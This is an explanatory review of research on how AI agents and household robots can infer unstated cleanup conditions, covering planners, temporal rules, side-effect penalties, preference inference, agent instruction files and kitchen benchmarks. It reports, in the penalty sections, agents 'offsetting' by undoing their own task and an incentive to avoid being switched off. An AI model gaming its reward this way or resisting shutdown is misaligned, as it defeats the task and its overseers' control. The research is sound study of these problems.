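In the second phase, the planner compares the effects of each step in the plan with the restore conditions. In the beer task, it finds that "the fridge is closed" was true at the start and that opening the fridge makes it false, so it adds closing the fridge as a cleanup goal. It then revises the existing plan, and can insert the new step in the middle so that the robot closes the door while it's standing there. The planner also checks the cleanup steps themselves, in case one of them makes a new mess. If it can't find a way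 to meet a cleanup goal, it drops that goal and tries the next. This puts safety first, the request second and tidiness third.

Weld and Etzioni admit this method can fail. Suppose the robot can open the bottle with the opener or by knocking its neck off against the table. A planner that ignores tidiness in the first phase may choose to break the bottle, and nothing in the second phase can repair it. The planner could backtrack and choose again, but in the worst case it would have to examine every possible way of meeting the request.

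Weld and Etzioni found that this problem didn't arise in the cases they investigated, because people have arranged kitchens and software so that most actions are easy to reverse. For example, an agent that unpacks a compressed file to print it can compress it again. This helps less with the agent that changed the user's time zone, because a real agent can lose the old value. Weld and Etzioni's planner can't, because they assume it starts with complete and correct information about the world.

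Planners have since become better at detecting some dead ends early. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies conditions that must stay false throughout a plan, and shows how a planner can learn from its own search which states make one of them unavoidable. Such conditions are closer to dont-disturb than to restore. To avoid the broken bottle, a planner would similarly need to detect messes it won't be able to clean up.

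### The eggs in the cake

Instead of listing every condition, a designer might tell the agent to restore everything to its initial state unless the goal implies a change. Suppose somebody then asks a robot to bake a cake, which uses all four eggs in the fridge. The goal "there is a cake on the table" doesn't imply that the eggs are gone, because somebody could have bought the cake. Read literally, the rule therefore requires the robot to put four eggs back in the fridge, and it will go to the shop for them if that is one of its available actions.

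The same rule gives the right answer for the mixing bowl, which was clean at the start and should be clean at the end. The rule doesn't distinguish between the eggs and the bowl, since the task changes both, but a person does, because the eggs become part of the cake and the bowl is only used to make it.

Weld and Etzioni used the example of an omelette to point out that a task may legitimately use up some resources, and that the question is how many. They suggested a further constraint, min-consume, that would make the agent use as little as possible, but feared that the agent might have to examine every plan to find the one that uses the least. The constraint would stop a robot from using six eggs where four would do, but it doesn't cover whether the robot should replace the four.

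What the robot should put back depends on the request, so the designer can't settle it with a permanent list of restore conditions. A list might cover bowls and doors but not eggs. If somebody then asks the robot to count the eggs, and it takes them out of the fridge to do so, it should put them back even though the list leaves them out.

### Rules about the whole run

Restore compares the first state with the last, so it can't express a requirement about what happens in between. Temporal logic can. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, use it to check whether robots in simulated homes behave safely. One of their rules is

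$$G(\text{OvenOn} \rightarrow F\ \text{OvenOff})$$

$G$ means "at every moment" and $F$ means "now or at some later moment", so whenever the oven is on, it must eventually be off. The researchers fill in a general template with the objects in each scene, using a database that marks ovens, stoves and similar objects as dangerous appliances, so people don't have to write a separate rule for each one. They then check agents' plans and simulated runs against the rules, and have found many violations.

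For a finished run, this rule only requires the oven to be off at the end, which an ordinary goal could also require. If the oven is off at the last moment, every earlier moment is followed by one when it's off, but if it's on at the last moment, there is no later moment when it could be off.

The temporal rule differs from restore when the oven was already on. Suppose someone has a chicken roasting and asks the robot for a beer. Restore doesn't require the robot to touch the oven, but the temporal rule would make it turn the oven off or fail.

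Temporal logic adds more when a rule mentions time or order. Zhan and colleagues give a version in which the oven must be off within ten minutes. That would distinguish a robot that turns the oven off promptly from one that leaves it on for six hours and remembers just before it finishes. The difference matters for anything that costs money while it runs, such as a rented server. Zhan and colleagues left timed rules out of their tests because current household simulators don't keep time accurately enough. (A ten-minute limit would also ruin the cake.)

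Rules about order use the operator "until". For example, a designer could require that the time zone stay unchanged until the agent has recorded the old value. This would prevent the agent from losing that value, which Weld and Etzioni assume can't happen in their planner.

It's easy to write a temporal rule that is too strict. In one of Zhan and colleagues' examples, a robot holding a knife must cut something at the very next step and put the knife down at the step after that. Taken literally, this rule forbids the robot to carry the knife from the drawer to the chopping board.

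### Subtracting points for change

All the rules so far protect only what somebody has named. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward, have looked for a method that doesn't require a list of things to protect. One idea in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is to penalise any change to the environment, but the paper warns that such an agent would also resist changes that come from nature or other people.

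Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give such penalties a general form:

$$\text{total reward} = R - \beta \cdot d(\text{state}, \text{baseline})$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the task and $d$ measures how far the present state is from a baseline, which serves as the reference state. The weight $\beta$ sets how much a change costs, and the agent pays at every step. The researchers compare three baselines:

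- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

The baselines and distance measures were tested in gridworlds, toy environments in which an agent moves between squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, agents using two of the three distance measures took the sushi off the belt, because the world would no longer match its starting state once the customer ate it. When the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had done nothing (the inaction baseline), they left the sushi alone, because the customer would have eaten it.

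### The beer task with a penalty

Suppose $d$ counts how many of three features have changed: whether the beer is out of the fridge, whether the cap is off, and whether the fridge door is open. The robot earns 100 points once, when it puts the open beer on the table. The weight is 1, and the robot keeps running for 20 more steps. These numbers are invented. The starting state and the inaction baseline are the same here because nothing else in the kitchen changes.

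| What the robot does after earning its reward | Features changed at the end | Penalty over the 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the beer on the table and the fridge open | 3 | 60 |
| Leaves the beer on the table and the fridge closed | 2 | 40 |
| Puts the beer back in the fridge and closes it | 1 | 25 |

Unlike the planners' goal, the penalty gives the robot a reason to close the fridge. The robot scores 20 points more with the fridge closed, although nobody told it that people like closed fridges. But it scores another 15 points by taking the guest's open beer and putting it back. That takes five steps, which cost 10 points in all, and each of the other 15 steps costs one point because the robot can't put the cap back on.

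Researchers call this undoing "offsetting". *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) warns that an agent with an inaction baseline may restore the default outcome once it has reached its goal. In Krakovna and colleagues' test, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off the end of a conveyor belt. With the inaction baseline and several of the measures they tried, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward, and put the vase back to break.

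*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent this. The robot now receives a penalty for each change only once, when it makes the change. Opening the fridge, taking the beer and removing the cap each add a penalty of 1. Putting the beer back would be a new change and add to the penalty, so the robot leaves the beer on the table.

Closing the fridge also counts as a new change, because the door would have stayed open if the robot had skipped that action. The robot therefore loses 1 point for closing it, which brings its total penalty to 4 points, compared with 3 if it leaves the fridge open. A designer could penalize only changes that make things worse. The robot would then lose nothing by closing the door, but it still wouldn't gain anything either.

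*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an agent has no reason to undo its own action. The agent opens the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent predicts after each action what would happen if it did nothing more, so that delayed effects like this are counted. It is therefore penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. Once it is outside, the broken vase is part of the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door. A baseline from the start of the task would give it a reason to do so.

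### Counting lost options

A simple count of changed features has other faults. Somebody has to choose the features, and the example above left out the bottle opener, so the robot can drop it anywhere without paying. The count also treats an open door and a missing cap as equally serious. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper therefore measures what the agent can no longer bring about. Let $R(s;x)$ be the reachability of state $x$ from state $s$. In a predictable world it equals $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps needed to get from $s$ to $x$ and $\gamma$ is a number no greater than 1. If the agent can't get there at all, it's 0. Relative reachability is the average loss compared with the baseline $b$:

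$$d(s;b) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(b;x) - R(s;x),\ 0\big)$$

where $S$ is the set of all states. Breaking a hundred vases costs more than breaking one, because it puts more states out of reach. An earlier measure, which looked only at whether the agent could get back to the baseline, gave both the same maximum penalty.

This works badly for the fridge. If $\gamma$ is 1, only irreversible changes count, so an open door carries no penalty because the robot could close it. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a value the researchers used, each state that is now one step further away loses about 1% of its reachability. Opening the door moves at most half of the states one step further away, so average reachability falls by no more than about 0.005. Removing the cap makes the half of the states with a capped bottle unreachable, so the average falls by about 0.5. The measure therefore penalizes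 opening the bottle, which the person asked for, roughly a hundred times as much as leaving the fridge open.

Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of extra scoring rules, which can be random. For each rule $i$, let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the best score the agent could still achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is

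$$\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

Turner and colleagues then divide the penalty by a scaling factor and multiply it by a weight. The idea is that a broken machine gets in the way of many goals, probably including the one the designer should have written. Five random rules were enough for good behaviour in one of their gridworlds. The penalty counts gains as well as losses because an agent penalized only for losses could avoid being switched off without any penalty.

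The future-tasks method in Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper comes closest to the reason people close fridges, which is that somebody may want cold milk tomorrow. It gives the agent extra reward based on how well it could carry out an unknown later task in the same place. Leaving the fridge open all night would reduce that reward because it would make getting cold milk harder. To stop the agent from interfering with other people, the method counts a later task only to the extent that the agent could also have done it after doing nothing.

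But the method assumes that the later task begins where the present one stops, with the same agent at work. That agent can close the fridge first in a step or two, so it again loses very little by leaving it open now. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes a related criticism of both this method and attainable utility preservation, which is that they protect the agent's own options. A robot could close the door in seconds, but the person who lives there may not notice that it's open until morning. Similarly, the coding agent could stop a server with one command, but the user doesn't know the server is there.

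In the 2020 tests, agents in gridworlds pushed boxes out of their way to collect coins and could leave the boxes stuck against walls. In the largest gridworld, an agent with no extra reward caused three side effects per run, and one with an approximate version of the future-tasks reward caused 1.04 on average. In the smaller ones, an agent with an exact version caused none. These figures cover side effects in general, mostly irreversible ones, and don't measure whether an agent cleans up.

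Most of the unstated conditions in the beer and date examples concern things the agent could easily put right but hasn't. A penalty for violating them therefore has to count reversible changes. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) conclude that such a penalty needs the stepwise baseline, since otherwise the agent may undo its own task. But with that baseline, the agent has no reason to close the door.

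### Can an agent undo only the right things?

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper makes a distinction that the penalties don't: an agent should undo an effect that was only a means to the goal, such as an open door, but not one that is part of the goal. They suggest keeping a baseline from the start of the task and rewarding the agent for every moment at which the task is complete. In the robot example, this means 5 points for each step that an open beer is on the table, instead of 100 points once. Over the 20 steps, the robot then scores highest by doing what the person wanted, which is to leave the beer on the table and close the fridge. That earns 60 points after penalties, compared with 40 if it leaves the fridge open and -25 if it puts the beer back.

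*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives three objections. First, a reward large enough to prevent undoing may also outweigh the penalty for side effects. At 100 points a step, for example, the robot would gain by knocking over a vase to arrive one step sooner. Second, some tasks, such as serving drinks all evening, have no moment of completion. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward has a reason to avoid being switched off and, in the beer task, would have a reason to stop the guest from picking up the bottle.

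Lindner and colleagues suggest using a diagram of causes and effects. The agent would leave alone whatever follows from reaching the goal and could undo anything else. This works for the beer, because the guest's drink follows from the beer being on the table, while the robot opened the fridge earlier to get the beer there and so could close it. But the method fails with the cake. The robot used up the eggs to make the cake, so their absence doesn't follow from the cake being made, and the robot could still lower its penalty by buying more. Lindner and colleagues also say they don't yet know how to extend the idea to tasks with no clear goal state, and they call offsetting "still an unsolved problem".

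Lindner and colleagues raise two further difficulties with any penalty of this kind. Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline, since a self-driving car that does nothing on a motorway will crash. The weight is also hard to set. In the original version of the beer example, the best plan that earns the 100 points incurs 34 points in penalties, 9 on the way and 25 afterwards. If the designer sets the weight at 3 instead of 1, the penalties total 102, which is more than the reward, so the robot does best by never fetching the beer. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent behaves well, but the agent may go straight from doing nothing to doing harm, with no useful setting in between.

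Researchers have since tried some of these methods in larger settings. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports that attainable utility preservation avoided many side effects there with a single random scoring rule. However, *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that such measures work only in fairly simple environments, because they need to observe the state of the world. That may be less of an obstacle for a coding agent, which can list a computer's files and running programs more easily than a robot can record the state of a kitchen. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Overman and Bayati adapt the penalty to language-model agents by having other models or checking programs score each action against a cautious alternative, but they tested it on harmful behaviour, not cleanup.

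Another approach accounts for other people's options. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) uses classical planning and defines side effects by how they affect other agents who share the environment. It turns these effects into penalties that an ordinary planner can minimise. A definition like this could explain why leaving a fridge open matters even if the robot could close it at any time, as long as someone specifies who else uses the fridge and what for.

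Lindner and colleagues also describe a method by Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein that comes close to Weld and Etzioni's order of priority. The agent learns a separate penalty for side effects and minimizes it while staying close to its best performance on the task. If the designer allows one extra step, the robot has time to close the fridge but not to go shopping for eggs.

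## Where can an agent find evidence of what nobody told it?

The rules and penalties described so far need a designer to specify which changes matter, such as open doors but not missing eggs. An agent may be able to work out some of this from its surroundings. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe that people have usually been using a place for some time before a robot starts work there, so the condition of the place already reflects what they want. If a vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking around it to avoid breaking it.

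### Reading a room

To turn this idea into a calculation, Shah and colleagues imagine that a person called Alice has been acting in the room for $T$ steps before the robot arrives. Let $s_0$ be the state the robot finds, and let $\theta$ be a guess about what Alice wants, expressed as points she gains or loses for each feature of the room. Many different histories could have ended in $s_0$, so the robot adds up their probabilities:

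$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $p(s_{-T})$ is the probability of the starting state, $\pi$ is the probability that Alice chooses action $a_t$, and $P$ is the probability of what happens next. In this model, Alice chooses almost at random between options of similar value and nearly always takes an option that is much better than the rest. The robot looks for the guess that makes $s_0$ most likely.

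Suppose that walking around the vase costs Alice 1 point of effort, while walking straight ahead costs no effort but breaks it. The robot compares two guesses: either Alice doesn't mind a broken vase, or it costs her 3 points. If the probability of each choice is proportional to $e^{\text{points}}$, an Alice who doesn't mind walks around the vase 27% of the time, and an Alice who minds does so 88% of the time. The robot thinks it equally likely that she has crossed the room never, once or twice, and it treats each crossing as a separate choice. (These numbers are invented.)

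| History that leaves the vase intact | Probability if Alice doesn't mind | Probability if she minds |
|---|---|---|
| She never crossed the room | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| She crossed once and walked around it | 0.090 | 0.294 |
| She crossed twice and walked around it both times | 0.024 | 0.259 |
| Total | 0.447 | 0.886 |

If the robot initially puts the chance that Alice minds at 50%, the intact vase raises that estimate to 0.886 / (0.886 + 0.447), or about 66%. If the robot knew that she had crossed ten times, it would be almost certain that she minds.

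A closed fridge is weaker evidence of what people want than an intact vase. A broken vase stays broken, so an intact one shows that nobody who crossed the room broke it, but a closed fridge shows only that the last person to use it shut the door.

Shah and colleagues tested the method in gridworlds against two penalties, one for any change in the room's features and one based on relative reachability. With all three, the robot avoided a vase in its path. In another test, a toy train needed a new battery every ten steps, and one of its two batteries was already gone. When the robot's instructions didn't mention the train, both penalties counted using the second battery as damage, so the agents using them let the train stop. The agent that considered Alice's history concluded that she wanted the train to run, and gave it the battery. The same reasoning could help with the eggs in the cake,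 since a half-empty egg box suggests that people in this house use eggs up. But the agent also concluded that Alice disliked batteries, because she would have left the room in nearly the same state if she had wanted fewer batteries instead of a running train.

The method failed when the vase was nowhere near Alice's route. She wouldn't have broken it in any case, so its survival wasn't evidence of what she wanted, and the robot walked through it. A coding agent has a similar problem if it finds no debugging scripts in a project, because the developers may delete such scripts or may never write any.

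The robot can also infer a job that nobody gave it. In one test it had no instructions, saw two apples in a basket near some trees, and started picking apples. That was correct in the test, but Shah and colleagues doubt that it is always desirable, because a robot might do the job it has inferred instead of the one Alice asked for. The inference also depends on how long Alice has been there. If the robot assumes she took 100 steps to collect two apples, it infers that she didn't care much about them.

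Adding up every possible history works only in tiny worlds. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, sample histories instead. They train models to guess what Alice did just before a given state, and use them to work backwards from the state the robot finds. They then simulate forwards from where the backward run ended, with a simulated Alice who acts on the current guess about what she wants. If the guess is that she wants the vase broken, the simulated Alice breaks it, but the vase is intact in the backward run, so the program changes the guess to reduce the mismatch.

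The method learned to balance fairly well from a single snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg. A much cruder method that just rewarded the agent for resembling the snapshot often did better at running. Neither team tested whether an agent cleans up after a task.

### A messy room whose owner dislikes mess

Lindner and colleagues mention a case that would be hard for their method. Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, so the robot can't easily tell how clean he wants it.

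Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that mess is worth −3 points to someone who dislikes it and the effort of tidying is worth −1. Someone who dislikes mess would leave the room messy 12% of the time, and someone who doesn't mind it would do so 73% of the time. If a robot starts out 50% confident that Bob dislikes mess, seeing his messy room lowers that to 14%. But if Bob is working nights and tidying is worth −4 points to him, the probabilities of leaving the mess rise to 73% and 98%, and the robot's confidence should fall only to 43%. A robot that doesn't know how busy Bob is will therefore be too confident that he doesn't mind mess.

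Bob may object to the robot's mess even if he doesn't mind his own. For example, he may know what is in each pile of paper on his desk but still not want the robot to leave packaging beside the desk.

The state of a place may also reflect several people's wishes. Lindner and colleagues assume that one person produced it, and say that settings with many people will probably need new algorithms. In a shared kitchen, one person may be tidying up after another who never cleans. In a software project, an earlier agent may have left the stray files, in which case they aren't evidence of what the user likes.

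### What most people would want

If its surroundings offer no evidence, an agent can fall back on what people usually want, which language models learn from the text they train on. In an early test of this, *Housekeep*, Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022) had a simulated robot tidy a house without telling it which objects were out of place. They asked 372 people where they would expect to find objects from 268 categories before and after tidying, and counted a place as correct if more than half of the people who judged it said so.

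The robot used a language model that is small by today's standards. It put 30% of objects in a correct place if it had trained on similar ones, and 23% if it hadn't. When Kant and colleagues gave it perfect knowledge of where people keep things, the 30% rose to 64%, so lacking this knowledge caused much of the failure. Tidying was the robot's assigned job, so these figures don't measure cleanup after some other job.

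The survey also found that people largely agreed about where to keep sports equipment, tools and stationery, but much less about fruit, medicines and packaged food, which different households keep in cupboards, on shelves, on the counter or in the fridge. A robot that follows the majority on these items will put them in the wrong place for some households.

Models can also leave out conditions that nearly everyone agrees on. In an example from *TaskGround*, a language model planned to put a dirty cup in the dishwasher and switch it on, but left out closing the door. The researchers' system adds such missing steps from a fixed set of household rules, such as closing an appliance before starting it. A fixed rule is enough here because dishwashers work the same way in every home, but there is no such rule for where to keep the medicine.

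### What this person wants

A few examples from the person concerned can be more useful than general knowledge. In *TidyBot*, Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) gave a language model examples of where someone keeps things and asked it to summarise them as a rule. For instance, if yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer, and dark purple and black shirts go in the closet, the model infers that light clothes go in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet. It then uses that rule to place new objects.

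They tested this on 96 written scenarios, each with between two and five places to put things and two examples for each place.

| What the model had to go on | New objects put in the right place |
|---|---|
| Common sense only | 45.6% |
| The person's examples | 78.5% |
| Its own summary of the examples | 91.2% |
| A summary written by a human | 97.5% |

The scenarios deliberately include many different ways of sorting, so the 45.6% measures how well common sense works when tastes vary and isn't an estimate for an average home. A real robot using the summaries put away 85.0% of objects correctly, and most of its failures were errors in seeing, recognising or handling objects.

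More than one rule may fit the same examples. Someone who keeps smart shirts in the closet and everything else in the drawer could have given the same four examples. If the robot has learned the rule about colour, it will put this person's black socks in the closet.

Newer systems need less help from the user. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) describes one that infers a person's preferences from a partly arranged room, without instructions, and allows for people who are happy with several places for the same object. The models that combined several kinds of evidence from the room did best in tests, which included judgements from 108 online raters. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes four reasons behind people's choices: practical use of space, habit, keeping related things together, and common sense. A robot can weight these differently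 for each person, which would help with someone who always leaves the bottle opener on the counter out of habit.

However, a robot that learns from a partly arranged room can repeat the mistake it would make in Bob's. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) notes that earlier methods typically assume everything already in the room is in the right place. Its system allows for misplaced objects, passes uncertain decisions to a language model, and doesn't place objects that aren't relevant.

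### What the project's files show

Software teams write down some of their habits. Many projects have an ignore file, which lists files that the version-control system should keep out of the project's history. If the list covers log files, a coding agent can infer that its log of test results doesn't belong in the shared code, though the user may still want the log on their own computer. Projects also ignore files that people need, such as local settings and passwords, so an agent that deletes everything on the list could do damage. Ignored files don't normally appear in the summary of what has changed, so an agent that checks only that summary will miss any it should have cleaned up.

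Many projects also have guides for contributors, and some now have instruction files for agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, found at least one agent file in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active projects. About half of the projects with agent files (49.7%) included a rule about verifying work before declaring it done. That figure is approximate, because language models sorted the rules by topic and often disagreed with a human reviewer, and it doesn't cover rules about cleaning up.

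Zarzycki also found that 74.0% of the instructions give no reason, which makes them harder to apply to new cases. For example, a file might include the instruction "delete temporary output when you finish" without explaining why. An agent can keep a small log if the purpose is to save disk space, but it may have to delete the log if the purpose is to keep customers' data off developers' computers.

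The harness typically loads AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md automatically, but an agent has to look for other guides itself. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave four agents tasks from 49 projects that have rules for AI contributions, such as which tests to run before submitting. The harness hadn't loaded the relevant rule in 347 runs, and the agents opened the file that contained it in only 12 of those (3.5%).

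Agents that read a rule may still not follow it. Yang and colleagues found that the four agents ran the required checks in 4% to 92% of their runs, and that copying the exact rule into the file the harness loads made almost no difference. After receiving a message that identified the rule they had broken, 90% to 100% of agents corrected the violation.

Other studies of instruction files give a mixed picture:

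- Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, report that agents followed the instructions well and did more testing as a result. The files raised costs by more than 20% and didn't significantly improve the agents' success at their tasks.
- *OctoBench* (2026) found a consistent gap between how well models solve coding tasks and how well they follow standing instructions.
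- Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, added a single rule to projects' existing files: put a certain comment in every function you add or change. With a direct instruction, Claude Opus 5 complied fully in 78.0% of sessions, and the weakest model in 1.3%.

None of these studies tested cleanup rules. But Tsuchida and colleagues also found that Opus 5's compliance fell to 64.2% when the rule began "If you add or modify a Python function". They suggest that an agent overlooks such rules more easily because it must first notice that the condition applies. People naturally write cleanup rules in this form, as in "if you start a server, stop it", so a direct version such as "stop every server you started" may work better. (They tried only one wording of each kind, so something else about the sentence may have caused the difference.)

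An agent can also learn unwritten habits from past commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history. *Learning to Commit* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an agent attempts an old task without seeing the answer, compares its attempt with the change the developers accepted, and writes notes on the difference for next time. In one set-up, the agent's changes differed in length from the developers' by an average of 159% without notes, mostly because of unnecessary code, and 69% with them. In another of the four set-ups, the difference rose slightly with notes, and the test covered only seven tasks in one project. It also measured unnecessary code in general, not leftover files.

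Past commits are incomplete evidence of how developers clean up after a task. If nobody has ever committed a debugging script, such scripts probably don't belong in the project. But the history doesn't show whether developers delete their scripts or keep them in a private folder, and it doesn't record servers they started and stopped.

Agents learn some conventions only from people. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes research by Khelifi and colleagues on how developers intervene when an agent submits a change. Most interventions were guidance, which included enforcing the project's conventions and explaining its particular circumstances.

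### What the agent itself has done

The agent's own action record is often the most useful evidence, because it shows what the agent created, opened, changed and started. Yang and colleagues kept a record of this kind to judge their agents, with the changes to files, the commits, the commands and the agent's messages. An agent could use a similar record to check its own work. For the date test, it might look like this:

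| Entry in the record | What the agent learns from it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a debugging script | The script isn't the user's | Very little |
| Started a local server | Which program to stop | Whether the user has begun to use the server |
| Changed the time zone | The value to put back | Whether the new value is part of the fix |
| Set aside the user's unsaved edits | Where the edits are | What to do if they conflict with the corrected line |
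| Wrote a log of test results | The log isn't the user's | Whether the user wants to keep it |

For most of these entries, the agent doesn't need to know whether the user is tidy. It changed the time zone only to make the test fail and no longer needs the change, so it can restore the earlier value. A robot that opened a closed fridge to get a beer can close it again without knowing why people keep fridges closed. It can put the bottle opener back on the table because the opener was there before, even if most people would keep it in a drawer. It needs to know people's preferences only for things that had no earlier place, such as the bottle cap.

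The record also protects other people's files. If a folder contains ten scripts with similar names, the agent may not be able to tell from the files alone which one it wrote. It needs to know this to follow a rule like the one in *KISS Sorcar*, which is to delete the files you created and no others.

However, an agent's record of its actions can leave out their effects. The agent may record that it ran the tests but not that the testing tool wrote forty temporary files, or that the server started a second program that kept running after the server stopped. To find these effects, the agent has to compare the computer's state before and after the task. That comparison won't reveal a documentation page that still describes the old behaviour, which the agent can find only by working out what else depended on that behaviour.

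The record can also go out of date while the agent works. If the user changes the time zone again during the task, restoring the recorded value would overwrite the user's choice. The agent should therefore check that the setting still has the value the agent gave it before restoring the recorded one.

The record also doesn't show what a change was for. After baking the cake, the robot still needs to know something about baking to return the bowl and not the eggs. General knowledge doesn't settle whether the agent should keep the log of test results. If the bank's past commits include similar logs, or its instruction file requires staff to keep test results, the agent has good reason to leave the log alone. If it finds no such evidence, it doesn't know whether anyone wants the log.

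## Do household agents leave the room in order?

A kitchen is a good place to test whether agents finish their tasks properly, because hardly anyone wants the tap left running, whereas people may disagree about whether to keep a log file. The check is also easy in a simulated kitchen, because the simulator tracks every tap and door.

*AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to making this check. The Microsoft Research benchmark has 108 tasks of 12 types, such as making toast or putting away the dishes, and 102 of them take place in a kitchen. Each type has its own goals, such as a toasted slice of bread on a plate. In every kitchen task, the coffee machine, toaster, stove and tap must also be off at the end, and the microwave and fridge must be closed.

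### Does the agent have to work this out?

The request doesn't mention these six conditions, but the agent also receives a list of rules about how the simulated kitchen works, and an agent that follows them will meet five of the six without inferring anything. To make coffee, for example, the agent must switch the machine on and then off. Similar rules apply to the toaster, the stove and the tap, and another rule is to close the microwave after taking out the food.

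The fridge is the exception. The printed rules say that food belongs there but don't tell the agent to close the door. (The paper omits two of the prompt's three worked examples, and one of those may show an agent closing the door.) But few tasks give the agent a reason to open the fridge, because the food and dishes it needs are always in view at the start. The agent has to put food in the fridge in three of the 108 tasks, and perhaps in nine others where it clears a dining table. So an agent that never closed a fridge would probably lose at most about 11 percentage points.

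The rules require the agent to close every cabinet and drawer after using it, but closed cabinets aren't among the six conditions, so an agent can leave cabinets open and still pass.

Here are the success rates with and without images. Without images, the agent had only the request, the rules, a list of objects and a record of its own actions.

| Model | Success with images | Success without images |
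|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.5% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.3% | 25.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 68.8% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.4% | 13.9% |
| GLM-4.6V | 30.6% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o | 23.4% | 4.2% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 7.4% | 7.9% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 5.8% | 6.7% |

These models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones would probably do better. More importantly, the scores are for whole tasks. Tupini and colleagues sort failures by why an action didn't work and why the attempt ended (for instance, the agent kept repeating itself), but not by which final condition the agent missed. So neither the scores nor the failure categories show how often an agent served the toast but left the toaster on.

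A kitchen task counts as a success only if all six conditions hold, so Claude Opus 4.5 must have left the kitchen in the required state in at least 75% of the kitchen tasks. The other 25% includes every kind of failure, such as not noticing a plate was dirty.

The results without images suggest that part of tidying can be done by rote. When Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded without seeing the kitchen, the toaster was off at the end, presumably because the model had followed the rule to switch it on and then off. Images may not help much here, since Tupini and colleagues say that the difference between a toaster being on and off can be extremely subtle in this simulator.

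### When the test ends by itself

AsgardBench's simulator checks the conditions after every action and ends the task as soon as they all hold, so the agent never has to decide that it has finished. In a real kitchen, an agent that served the toast with the toaster still on might consider the job done and leave. In AsgardBench it gets another turn, which hints that something is missing, and it passes if it switches the toaster off before it runs out of steps. The step limit is generous, at one and a half to two times the length of a known solution. The benchmark can therefore detect an agent that doesn't know how to leave the kitchen in order, but not one that could do so but would stop too early.

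The six conditions also don't require the agent to clean up most of its mess or put most things back. To wash a mug, the agent may first have to take a wine bottle and a potato out of the sink, and it can leave them on the counter. A pan has to be clean at the end only if it was dirty at the start, so an agent that fries an egg in a clean pan doesn't have to wash it. The knife and the sponge can stay wherever the agent last put them.

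### Passing with the tap running

*SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) has the agent decide when to stop in 870 simulated household tasks. A model chooses each step, such as opening a cabinet, and a fixed program carries it out. The program makes no mistakes apart from some deliberate mishaps, such as a dropped cup, so failures come from the model's decisions. The agent succeeds if it stops and the simulated home then meets every condition on the task's list.

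The lists mostly repeat the request. The examples below come from the researchers' task templates, and the last column shows what an agent could leave behind without failing.

| Request | Conditions for success | What the agent could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Wash a bowl, put it in the cabinet and close the cabinet | Bowl clean and in the cabinet; cabinet closed | The tap running |
| Wash a potato, heat it, put it in the cabinet and close the cabinet | Potato clean, hot and in the cabinet; cabinet closed | The tap running; the microwave on or open |
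| Heat a potato, put it on a plate, and leave the microwave closed and off | Potato hot and on the plate; microwave closed and off | Little of importance |
| Slice an apple and put it on a plate | Apple sliced and on the plate | The knife anywhere |

The agent heats a potato in the second and third tasks, but it has to close the microwave and switch it off only in the third, because the principal asks for this only there. In the first two tasks, the principal names one finishing step, closing the cabinet, and doesn't mention the tap. This doesn't suggest that the principal left out turning off the tap on purpose, though a partial list can suggest that about other steps.

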